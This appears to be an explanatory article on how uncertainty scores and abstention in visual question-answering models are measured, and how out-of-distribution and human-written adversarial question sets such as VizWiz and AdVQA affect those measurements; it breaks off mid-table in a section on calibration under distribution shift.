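# Out-of-distribution and adversarial questions as a test of uncertainty estimates in multimodal models

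## Uncertainty scores, abstention and how they are measured

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes images, audio or video together with text. Many of these models answer questions in text. An uncertainty score is a number attached to an answer that should be higher the more likely the answer is to be wrong, while a confidence score should be lower. With a good score, a system can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person.

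How good an uncertainty score looks depends on the test questions. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* that early evaluations of abstention on questions about images took their test questions from the same dataset as the training data. These are in-distribution questions. Out-of-distribution questions come from a different source, and adversarial questions are ones that people write or choose because some model gets them wrong. Dancette and colleagues expect users of a real system to ask both of these kinds, and a score that works on in-distribution questions may fail on them.

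### The task and its grading

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) built a dataset of about 760,000 questions on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. Some questions need only recognition ("How many bikes are there?"), while others need common sense, such as whether the person in the picture is expecting company.

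In their best model, one network turned the image into a list of numbers, a second did the same for the question, and a third combined the two lists and assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data. The model then output the most probable answer. Those 1,000 answers covered 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data, and the model could never produce the rest. Later models of this type choose among 3,129 answers, which Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, describe as standard practice. Generative models instead write the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each token.

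People often disagree about the right answer, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question from ten different workers. If $n$ of them gave the answer that the model gives, its accuracy on that question is

$$\text{Acc} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right).$$

The official grading code, which VQA's *Results Format Overview* describes, averages this quantity over the ten ways of leaving one worker out. Suppose that three workers gave the model's answer. In seven of the ten cases, all three remain and the mark is 1. In the other three, two remain and the mark is 2/3, so the average is 0.9. The model gets 0.6 if two workers gave its answer, 0.3 if one did, and full marks if at least four did. Two answers match only if they are identical after the code converts them to lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits.

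Under exact matching, a model that answers "dog" where the label is "dogs" can lose the mark, as the survey *Visual question answering* (2025) notes. Agrawal and colleagues accepted this because softer measures of similarity tend to group words that a grader must keep apart, such as "left" and "right". Their human subjects scored 83.30% on the photographs under the same rule, and 95.77% on yes/no questions. The rule can also be too lenient. When the workers split, "yes" and "no" can both earn the highest mark, as an older survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), describes. These faults affect every measure of uncertainty, because each one compares a score with a judgment of whether the answer is right.

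### Answering or abstaining

In the standard task, the model must answer every question. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model assisting people with visual impairments should not have to, because they probably cannot check its answers. A blind user who asks for the brand name on a package is better served by "I don't know" than by a guess. Similarly, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. This safeguard does not work when the network is confidently wrong, a danger that *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) illustrates with another medical example.

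Selective prediction means answering only when the confidence score reaches a threshold. The answering function $f$ takes an input $x$, made up of an image and a question, and returns an answer $f(x)$. The confidence score $g(x)$ is a number for that answer. With a threshold $\gamma$, the whole system is

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \gamma \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x) < \gamma. \end{cases}$$

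The two parts are separate, so a developer can improve $g$ without changing a single answer. Researchers have obtained $g$ in several ways:

- the probability that the model itself assigns to its answer;
- a confidence that the model states in words or figures when asked;
- the output of a selector, a small model trained to predict whether the main model's answer is right;
- the agreement among the model's answers to several rephrasings of one question;
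- the spread of the answers when the model answers the same question many times with some randomness.

When a model chooses from a fixed list, a simple score is the probability of its top answer, usually called MaxProb. Probabilities are harder to interpret for free text, partly because multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) avoids this by taking their geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 but a geometric mean of about 0.71. Many wordings can also express the same meaning, so a token probability mixes doubt about the wording with doubt about the fact, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. Whitehead and colleagues encountered a similar problem even with a fixed list, where two synonyms can split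 the probability and leave a correct answer with a low MaxProb.

Stated confidence needs no access to the model's internals, but several studies have found it too high in multimodal models, according to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also includes two variants. In one, the model is given its own answer and judges whether it is true or false, and the probability of "true" is the score. In the other, the model may write "UNKNOWN" instead of an answer. This refusal has no score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

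### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Over a test set $D$,

$$C(\gamma) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[g(x) \ge \gamma], \qquad r(\gamma) = \frac{\sum_{x \in D} (1 - \text{Acc}(x))\,\mathbb{1}[g(x) \ge \gamma]}{\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[g(x) \ge \gamma]},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With VQA grading an answer can be partly wrong, and an answer that earns 0.6 adds 0.4 of an error.

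This example ranks ten answers, each either right or wrong, from most to least confident. The last two columns show what happens when the threshold equals a row's confidence, so that the system gives that row's answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
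| 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.50 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and generally raises risk, though not at every step. Coverage at risk (C@R) is the largest coverage that keeps risk at or below a limit $R$:

$$C@R = \max_{\gamma} C(\gamma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(\gamma) \le R.$$

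In the example, C@20% is 60%. The system can answer six questions with one error, and a seventh answer would raise the risk to 28.6%. C@1%, which allows one error in a hundred answers, is only 30%, because any threshold low enough to include the wrong answer at 0.85 exceeds that limit. If that wrong answer had a confidence of 0.99, C@1% would drop to zero while C@20% stayed at 60%. Coverage at strict risk limits is therefore very sensitive to a few confident errors, which adversarial questions can produce.

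In practice, models can answer few questions at strict risk limits. Whitehead and colleagues tested CLIP-ViL, which had 70.01% accuracy on held-out questions from its own dataset. With MaxProb as the confidence score, it could answer 6.83% of them at 1% risk, while a perfect confidence score would have allowed 65.71%. More recent work uses the same measure on harder material. *SIEVES* (2026) reports it at seven risk limits from 1% to 30%, on test sets that include photographs taken by blind users, and *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) applies it to questions about video with sound.

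Some authors also report the area under the curve of risk against coverage, which averages risk over all coverage levels; lower is better. Risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, since it gives no answers. At the left end of the curve, risk is calculated from few answers, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting it when the system has accepted fewer than 50 answers.

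### Discrimination and calibration

Risk and coverage depend on the model's accuracy as well as on its score. To judge the score by itself, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the reading that is easiest to use. Pick one right answer $x^+$ and one wrong answer $x^-$ at random; the AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting half:

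$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(g(x^+) > g(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(g(x^+) = g(x^-)\big).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 0.85 outranks three right answers and the wrong answer at 0.60 outranks one, so 20 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

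AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and it uses only the order of the scores. Calibration concerns the values of the scores, and it is perfect if, among all answers with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The ten answers have a mean confidence of 0.695 and an accuracy of 0.6, so on average the confidence is too high.

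Expected calibration error (ECE) refines that comparison. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The choice of bins affects ECE, especially in small samples. The example has an ECE of 0.095 with two bins and 0.195 with five. Using five bins separates the answers at 0.70 and 0.80, whose accuracy exceeded their confidence, from the others, so gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. Wieczorek and colleagues use 15 bins on far larger test sets.

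Good calibration does not imply good discrimination. Wieczorek and colleagues describe this case in general form. For example, a model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. No threshold helps, because the system either answers everything at 40% risk or answers nothing. The scores for the ten answers above are less well calibrated but far more useful for abstention.

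Scores can also rank answers well but be badly calibrated. Halving every confidence in the example ruins the calibration, with a mean of about 0.35 against an accuracy of 0.6, but doesn't change the AUROC or any C@R. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a real instance in a classifier of handwritten digits. Its AUROC for detecting its own errors was 97%, but its predictions for the digits it misread still had a mean probability of 86%, which would have badly misled anyone who took it at face value.

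Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern networks had become overconfident as they grew deeper and more accurate, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Improving calibration is only part of what abstention requires. Wieczorek and colleagues found that standard recalibration methods gave small but consistent gains in selective prediction.

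Some papers report a Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better calibration, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns. The ten answers score 0.17, while the perfectly calibrated model that always reports 60% scores 0.24.

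### A price on errors

A user may find it easier to say how bad a wrong answer is than to name a tolerable error rate. Whitehead and colleagues therefore proposed effective reliability, which gives each question a value that depends on the cost $c$ of an error:

$$\Phi_c(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Acc}(x) & \text{if the system answers and } \text{Acc}(x) > 0 \\ -c & \text{if the system answers and } \text{Acc}(x) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if it abstains.} \end{cases}$$

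The system's score is the mean over all questions. An answer that only one of the ten workers gave still scores 0.3 and is not penalized, so the measure is more lenient towards partly right answers than risk is.

With the threshold at 0.70, the system in the example gives five right answers and one wrong one. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, its effective reliability is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. If the penalty is 10, it is (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5, which is worse than never answering. A threshold of 0.90 would score 0.3 with either penalty. Perfect abstention would score 0.6, the model's accuracy, and no threshold can score higher.

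The change of sign follows from a break-even point. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected value of $p - c(1-p)$, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of $c$, answering is better than abstaining only when the rate of correct answers is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and about 99% for 100. The example system is right on 83% of its six answers, which is enough for a penalty of 1 but not for 10. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* bases its utility measure on the same condition, but its parameter is the required rate of correct answers instead of the penalty. If the system is calibrated, so that its confidences are true probabilities, an operator can set the confidence threshold directly at $c/(1+c)$. Otherwise the operator has to use labelled examples to find the threshold.

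Whitehead and colleagues computed the measure, in percent, with penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for a wrong answer. CLIP-ViL with no option to abstain scored 47.68, −153.27 and −2162.82 respectively. With MaxProb and a suitable threshold it scored 54.77, 21.93 and 2.82, and its coverage fell from 82% to 38% to 7%. At the highest penalty, the system was hardly better than one that never answers. A few faulty labels could distort such a score, so the researchers checked the penalised answers by hand. The great majority were real errors, and the ranking of the methods did not change. Wieczorek and colleagues found their results stable only up to a penalty of about 100, or down to a risk limit of about 0.5%.

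### Where the threshold comes from

A weakness of C@R is that its threshold is chosen to maximise coverage on the test set, which requires labels that a working system lacks. Wieczorek and colleagues defend this practice because, if thresholds were fixed beforehand, two methods would end up at different risks and their coverages could not be compared. Effective reliability avoids the problem because the researcher picks the threshold that maximises it on validation data and then applies that threshold unchanged to the test questions.

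*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which treats single claims about an image, uses a stricter procedure that comes with a guarantee. It takes a labelled calibration set and chooses the lowest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the risk, rather than the observed risk, stays below the target. In small samples, the bound can be far above the observed risk. Three accepted answers without an error, as at the top of the example, have an observed risk of zero but a 95% upper bound of 63%. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 299 accepted answers without an error, and more if the developer tries several thresholds. Coverage can drop sharply even at looser limits. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a paper on medical VQA, cites a test on whether objects are present in an image, where keeping false claims below 5% meant abstaining on over 80% of claims.

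The guarantee assumes that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same source. Whitehead and colleagues had such data, and thresholds from their validation set produced nearly the intended risk on their test set. Dancette and colleagues state that a threshold chosen for a given risk on in-distribution questions does not produce the same risk on out-of-distribution questions. They still chose all their thresholds on in-distribution data, because a developer does not know in advance what users will ask.

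## What makes a question out-of-distribution or adversarial

Whether a question is out-of-distribution or adversarial depends on the model. The same question can be out-of-distribution for one model but not another, depending on their training data, and a question that one model answers incorrectly may be easy for another.

The two relations can come apart. Let $v$ be an image, $q$ a question about it and $a$ the right answer. A source of questions then has a joint distribution

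$$p(v,q,a) = p(v)\,p(q \mid v)\,p(a \mid v,q),$$

and a different source can change any of the three factors. People may take other photographs, ask other things about them, or answer in another style ("on table" instead of "table"). Adversarial selection keeps a question only if the model's answer $f(v,q)$ is wrong, which gives the distribution $p(v,q,a \mid f(v,q) \neq a)$. A researcher could select such questions from a model's own test set. Each one would be an in-distribution question, but together they would no longer be a representative sample of their source.

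In image classification, "adversarial" often refers to tiny pixel changes that flip a model's prediction. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) distinguish these changes from questions that people write to defeat a model, because the image stays the same and a person could reasonably ask the question.

### Difficult and unanswerable questions

Out-of-distribution questions need not be difficult. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's PaliGemma-3B on the visual question-answering dataset VQAv2, then tested it on nine other datasets. One of them, IV-VQA, contains photographs edited to remove an object irrelevant to the question. The model scored 94.43% on IV-VQA, compared with 86.29% on VQAv2's validation questions.

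Adversarial questions are not necessarily difficult for people. Sheng and colleagues' AdVQA dataset consists of questions that a strong model of the time answered incorrectly, yet people score 91.18% on it, about ten points higher than on VQAv2.

A question is unanswerable if the image does not contain the information needed, for instance because the photograph is blurred or the question is unrelated to the image. The model should then say that it cannot answer. Unanswerable questions can be in-distribution if the training data contain enough of them. A model that has learned to reply "unanswerable" may do so too often. In a study described below, models tuned on photographs by blind people gave that reply or a similar one to 35% of the questions in VQAv2, all of which should have an answer.

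### Kinds of shift

Researchers usually measure distribution shift relative to VQAv2, a dataset of 1.1 million questions about images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. VQAv2 has about 265,000 images and pairs similar ones that have different answers to the same question, so that the wording alone is a poor guide to the answer.

VQA under Changing Priors (VQA-CP) changes the link between question type and answer. It sorts VQAv2's questions into new training and test sets so that answers common for a type of question in the training set are rarer in the test set, and vice versa. If "2" were the usual answer to "how many" questions in training, it would be less common in the test. The right answer to each question stays the same, so only a model that relies on the link should score lower. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić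 and colleagues (2022) found that ViLBERT, an early pretrained model for images and text, scored 66.7% on VQAv2 and 42.5% on VQA-CP. The newer ALBEF fell from 72.1% to 49.6%.

A method that explicitly corrects for this kind of bias lost only 9.9 points. Such results may overstate progress, because a developer who knows how VQA-CP's test set differs from its training set can design a method around that difference. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020) cites a finding that random answers could beat the best methods on some question types. The paper also describes GQA-OOD, which similarly reorganises GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from templates. Many of these questions combine several steps of reasoning.

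Whether a question is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. VQA-CP was largely in-distribution for the PaliGemma-3B model that Huang and colleagues tested, because they had tuned it on VQAv2's training set rather than VQA-CP's. VQA-CP redivides VQAv2's training and validation questions, and its test set has 219,928 questions, while VQAv2's validation set has only 214,354. At least 5,000 of the test questions, and probably far more, must therefore have been in the tuning data. The model scored 86.21% on VQA-CP, almost exactly its score on VQAv2.

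**Outside knowledge.** Answering OK-VQA's questions requires knowledge about the world as well as the image. Its photographs come from COCO, like VQAv2's, so it gives a model trained on VQAv2 new kinds of questions about familiar kinds of scenes. Huang and colleagues class it as "far" out-of-distribution, a group they define as having different sources for both images and text, although only OK-VQA's text has a different source from VQAv2's.

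**New images and new questions.** VizWiz consists of about 31,000 photographs that blind people took, each with a question they asked aloud. The questions are more conversational than VQAv2's, and 21% involve reading text in the picture. Many photographs are out of focus, badly lit or miss the object the question is about, and 28% of the questions are unanswerable. The answers also differ so much that a model limited to the 3,129 usual VQAv2 answers could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz.

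A low score on VizWiz is hard to interpret because the dataset combines all these changes. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested their model LLaVA-1.5 on VizWiz without training it on that dataset. When they added an instruction to reply "Unanswerable" if the picture was insufficient, the model's accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. If those questions make up 28% of the test, this gain alone raised overall accuracy by about 16 points.

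The following table gives PaliGemma-3B's accuracy after ordinary tuning on VQAv2, from Huang and colleagues' tests.

| Test set | Main difference from VQAv2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | none | 86.3% |
| IV-VQA | an irrelevant object erased | 94.4% |
| VQA-CP | answer frequencies by question type | 86.2% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | wording of the question | 78.9% |
| AdVQA | questions that defeated a model | 49.8% |
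| OK-VQA | outside knowledge | 48.3% |
| TextVQA | reading text in the image | 42.1% |
| VizWiz | photographs and questions by blind people | 22.9% |

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure the size of each shift. A network represents an image, a question or both together as a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding. They computed the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the embeddings of VQAv2's training data, and then the Mahalanobis distance of every test question:

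$$S(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The model tended to be less accurate on datasets with a greater average distance, with correlations of −0.78 for the joint embeddings of image and question, −0.74 for images and −0.63 for questions. But distance does not capture everything that makes a test hard. Huang and colleagues place AdVQA among the "near" datasets, yet the model did almost as badly on it as on OK-VQA.

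### What a change of dataset cost in 2022

Most of these test sets deliberately change one thing. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues instead studied how a model handles questions from a dataset it was not tuned on, which they considered closer to the experience of real users. They used VQAv2, GQA, VizWiz and Visual Genome, a dataset whose questions concern either a whole image or a region of it. They tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on all four without further adaptation.

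ViLBERT and ALBEF each came in two versions, one that chose from a fixed list of answers and one that wrote its answer freely. The researchers also varied whether the models had first learned from pairs of images and text, and ran 128 experiments in all. These are the accuracies of the version of ALBEF that wrote its answers, after pretraining on 14 million images:

| Tuned on | VQAv2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
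|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | **72.1%** | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | **64.2%** | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | **44.6%** | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | **47.1%** |

The in-distribution result, in bold, is the highest in every column. The smallest loss was about five points, on Visual Genome after tuning on VQAv2. On VizWiz, the best model tuned on another dataset scored 27 points below the one tuned on VizWiz. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly learned to solve particular datasets rather than the general task.

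Answers missing from the tuning data explain only part of the loss. On VizWiz questions whose answers were common in both the tuning and test data, ALBEF scored 52.9% after tuning on VizWiz and 29.0% after tuning on VQAv2, so most of the gap remained.

They found other causes when they examined individual errors. A version of ViLBERT tuned on VQAv2 often answered "2" when the right answer was "1". Another, tuned on Visual Genome, answered "helmet" when asked what protective gear a skateboarder was wearing, although he wore none. Models also depended on how a question was worded. Questions about dogs in GQA usually contain the word "animal" ("What kind of animal ...?"), while a question in Visual Genome may be "Who is holding the Frisbee?". For questions with the answer "dog", a model tuned on GQA was 47 points less accurate on Visual Genome than on GQA.

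Some of the supposed errors were acceptable answers. The researchers showed each ViLBERT answer to five people and counted it as right if at least four accepted it. They did this for 10,000 questions from each dataset except VizWiz, where 1,440 remained after they removed the unanswerable ones. Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher than under automatic grading. For example, all five people accepted "helmet" where the label was "helmets", and "laptop" as the device on a table where the label was "cell phone".

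The gain was larger for models that wrote their own answers, because their wording varies more. On most datasets it was also larger for out-of-distribution questions, since a model cannot learn the expected wording from a dataset it has never seen. Out-of-distribution accuracy remained lower after the regrading, but by a smaller margin. The people split three to two on 32% of the questions, so their judgments were not an unambiguous standard either.

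Strict grading can make an uncertainty score look worse than it is on unfamiliar datasets, because it more often marks acceptable, high-confidence answers there as wrong.

The study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, because ViLBERT and ALBEF had 240 and 450 million parameters and the researchers left models trained on billions of images to later work. The grading problem still affects any test that relies on string matching.

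### How people and a model produced AdVQA

By 2021 the best models were close to human agreement on VQAv2, but anyone who tried them out could easily find mistakes. Sheng and colleagues therefore put a model in the loop, so that people could see its answers while they wrote their questions. The model was MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA Challenge. They collected the questions in three stages.

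1. **Writing.** Paid workers saw a COCO photograph and typed questions, which the model answered at once. They continued until they believed that they had fooled it or had tried at least ten questions, and they could skip a photograph after three failed attempts. A magnifier let them ask about small details.
2. **Checking.** Two other workers saw the image, the question and the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was wrong. They also judged whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" fails this test because it needs no image. A third worker settled disagreements.
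3. **Answering.** Ten workers answered each remaining question, as in VQAv2. They could choose "unanswerable", which gave a last chance to catch bad questions. The team mixed in questions with known answers to identify careless workers.

The workers wrote 75,669 questions and claimed to have fooled the model with 33,074 of them. The checkers confirmed 28,522, or 37.69% of all the questions written. These make up AdVQA, with 5,123 questions for validation and 23,399 for testing. Workers took a little under four minutes on average per successful question.

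| | VQAv2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy in the loop | 73.56% | 10.33% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 71.36% | 26.64% |
| UNITER (large) | 73.57% | 26.94% |
| VisualBERT | 70.37% | 28.70% |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66% | 33.52% |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.47% | 26.90% |
| Most common answer for each answer type | – | 27.39% |

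Most models that saw the image did no better than a fixed guess for each type of answer. They did worse on yes/no questions, where VisualBERT scored 55.51% and always answering "no" scored 62.28%. A likely reason is that a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, and the question entered the dataset only if the model in the loop had given that answer. Another model with similar biases will tend to give the same wrong answer. VILLA, which was trained to withstand small numerical perturbations, reached only 25.79%, so that kind of robustness did not help against questions written by people.

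The 10.33% accuracy is a poor measure of the model's weakness, because selecting questions that the copy in the loop got wrong would push that copy's accuracy towards zero however good the model was. The remaining accuracy probably comes from questions on which the ten workers disagreed and some gave the model's answer. On a subset where all ten agreed, its accuracy was about 0.1%. A fairer measure is the share of attempts to defeat the model that succeeded, which was 37.69%. The model already lost about 26% of the marks on ordinary VQAv2 questions, so people trying to defeat it made it fail more often, but much less often than an accuracy of 10.33% suggests.

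For the same reason, AdVQA cannot test an uncertainty score for that copy of the model. Measuring how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones requires a reasonable number of both.

### Familiar photographs, unfamiliar questions

AdVQA and VQAv2 both use photographs from COCO. The models were not trained on AdVQA's photographs, but they were trained on similar ones, so $p(v)$ hardly changes. The datasets differ mainly in their questions. Questions with a number as the answer rise from 12.31% of VQAv2's test set to 41.91% of AdVQA's, while yes/no questions fall from 38.36% to 17.89%. AdVQA's questions are also longer, averaging 7.8 words instead of 6.3, and more of them involve text in the image. About half of the distinct answers in AdVQA never occur in VQAv2's training data.

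AdVQA is out-of-distribution in its questions and answers, though not in its images. When Sheng and colleagues tuned VisualBERT further on AdVQA's small validation set, its test accuracy rose from 28.70% to 33.10%, and ViLBERT gained a similar amount, so some of the difficulty came from a mismatch that training could reduce. Missing answers were a smaller obstacle than the new vocabulary suggests, because a standard list of VQAv2 answers covered 77.2% of the validation questions.

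### Old adversarial questions and new models

A second copy of MoViE+MCAN, with the same design but a different random starting point, scored 16 points higher on AdVQA than the copy the workers had tried to fool. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had partly adapted to the quirks of that one copy, though they also note that they used AdVQA's validation set to choose the best version of every other model. Either way, some questions that are adversarial for a model stop being so when developers retrain that same model.

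A larger part of the difficulty carried over to other models from 2021, and some of it persisted in later models. PaliGemma-3B scored 30.46% on AdVQA before tuning on VQAv2 and 49.82% after. The best tuning method Huang and colleagues tested reached 50.99%, about 40 points below human accuracy. Because PaliGemma-3B is a small model from 2024, these figures don't show the limits of the strongest models of 2026.

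People wrote AdVQA's questions to defeat an earlier model. A 2026 model may answer any of them correctly, and nobody selected them because of its own mistakes. For such a model, AdVQA is better described as an out-of-distribution test than as an adversarial one, with an unusual number of questions about counting, small details and text. It may entirely miss the new model's characteristic errors, including those the model makes with high confidence. Finding these errors requires putting the new model in the loop, as Sheng and colleagues proposed for future versions of the dataset.

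*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tests uncertainty scores on OK-VQA, VizWiz and a set called ADVQA. That name may not refer to AdVQA, because the paper cited is the one for Adversarial VQA, a separate dataset that another team released in 2021.

### When the training data include the test's source

OK-VQA is in-distribution for LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, although many papers treat it as an out-of-distribution test. Liu and colleagues list 665,000 items in the model's tuning data, including about 83,000 from VQAv2, 72,000 from GQA and 9,000 from OK-VQA. They merged all questions about one image into a single item, and VQAv2's training set has 82,783 images, so the model has probably seen nearly all of that set. The test questions in these three datasets differ from the training questions but come from the same sources,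 so VQAv2 and GQA are in-distribution too. VizWiz is not on the list, which makes it a better candidate for an unfamiliar test.

The mistake affects how people read results on uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tests several scores on answers from LLaVA-1.5 and attributes one score's poor results on OK-VQA and AdVQA to "adversarial and out-of-distribution scenarios". That score depends on a separately trained component, to which OK-VQA may well be new, but OK-VQA is not new to LLaVA-1.5 itself. A good result on OK-VQA with LLaVA-1.5 is therefore no evidence that a score still works when the questions come from a new source.

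The tuning data of LLaVA-1.5 are public, but Liu and colleagues note that Qwen-VL, a model from the same year, used in-house data that outsiders cannot inspect. Nobody outside the company can therefore compute a distance like Huang and colleagues', which requires the mean and covariance of the training set. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues remark that out-of-distribution settings are hard to define even for models whose main difficulty is the amount of pretraining data.

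Calling a question "out-of-distribution" for such a model is a guess about what data the developer collected. New, unpublished questions can rule out memorised answers, but they may still be of a familiar kind. A new question about the colour of a bus, for example, resembles many in VQAv2. A tester can report what is known about the questions, such as that blind people took the photographs or that workers wrote the questions in 2021 to fool a particular model, and leave open how unfamiliar they are to the model under test.

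## Why good in-distribution results do not carry over

There is a five-step argument against expecting users to get the same performance when a developer measures a good C@1% on in-distribution questions. In this argument, a "shifted" question is out-of-distribution, adversarial or both.

1. Users of a deployed system ask some shifted questions.
2. The model is less accurate on them.
3. Its confidence falls by less than its accuracy.
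4. Right answers no longer rank as reliably above wrong ones.
5. A threshold chosen on familiar questions therefore lets through more errors than the developer intended.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and the last can hold even if the fourth does not.

### Shifted questions and lower accuracy

It is plausible that users ask shifted questions, but few measurements support this. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the example of online services whose data change with the time of day, the season or popular trends. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, expect that only some of a system's questions will resemble its training data. They tested an equal mixture of familiar and shifted questions, and Dancette and colleagues tested mixtures with 10% to 67% shifted questions. Both teams chose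 these shares for their experiments rather than estimating them from real traffic. A sceptic could also argue that a model trained on a large part of the internet will meet few questions of an entirely new kind. Blind people really asked the questions in VizWiz, so the share is not always zero, but VizWiz does not show how large it is for any other service.

There is better evidence that accuracy falls. In a text-only study, Kamath and colleagues tuned BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. The model gave the exact answer to 80.95% of SQuAD's questions, but to only 48.43% on TriviaQA, 40.45% on the news questions of NewsQA and 17.98% on SearchQA. It averaged 38.9% over five unfamiliar datasets.

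Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the grading. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the most confident answers on TriviaQA that the exact-match rule had marked wrong. In 62 cases, the model had given a valid alternative or a slightly longer or shorter stretch of the right text. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the figure was 34. The proportion among all apparent errors may differ, since these were the most confident ones. When accuracy falls from 81% to 39%, even generous regrading would leave a large loss. Shifted questions can also be easy, as PaliGemma-3B's results on edited photographs showed, and abstaining on all of them would discard many right answers.

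### Confidence that falls too little

A fall in accuracy would do little harm if confidence fell with it, because the system would abstain more often. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested whether confidence does fall with accuracy, using images, text and ad clicks. Their main experiments used image classifiers for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set with known labels.

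They compared several ways of obtaining probabilities, including temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out familiar data, before turning them into probabilities. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many runs. Each ensemble averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the ECE over the 80 shifted versions. The upper quartile is the value that the ECE reached or exceeded in a quarter of them.

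| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted probabilities | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
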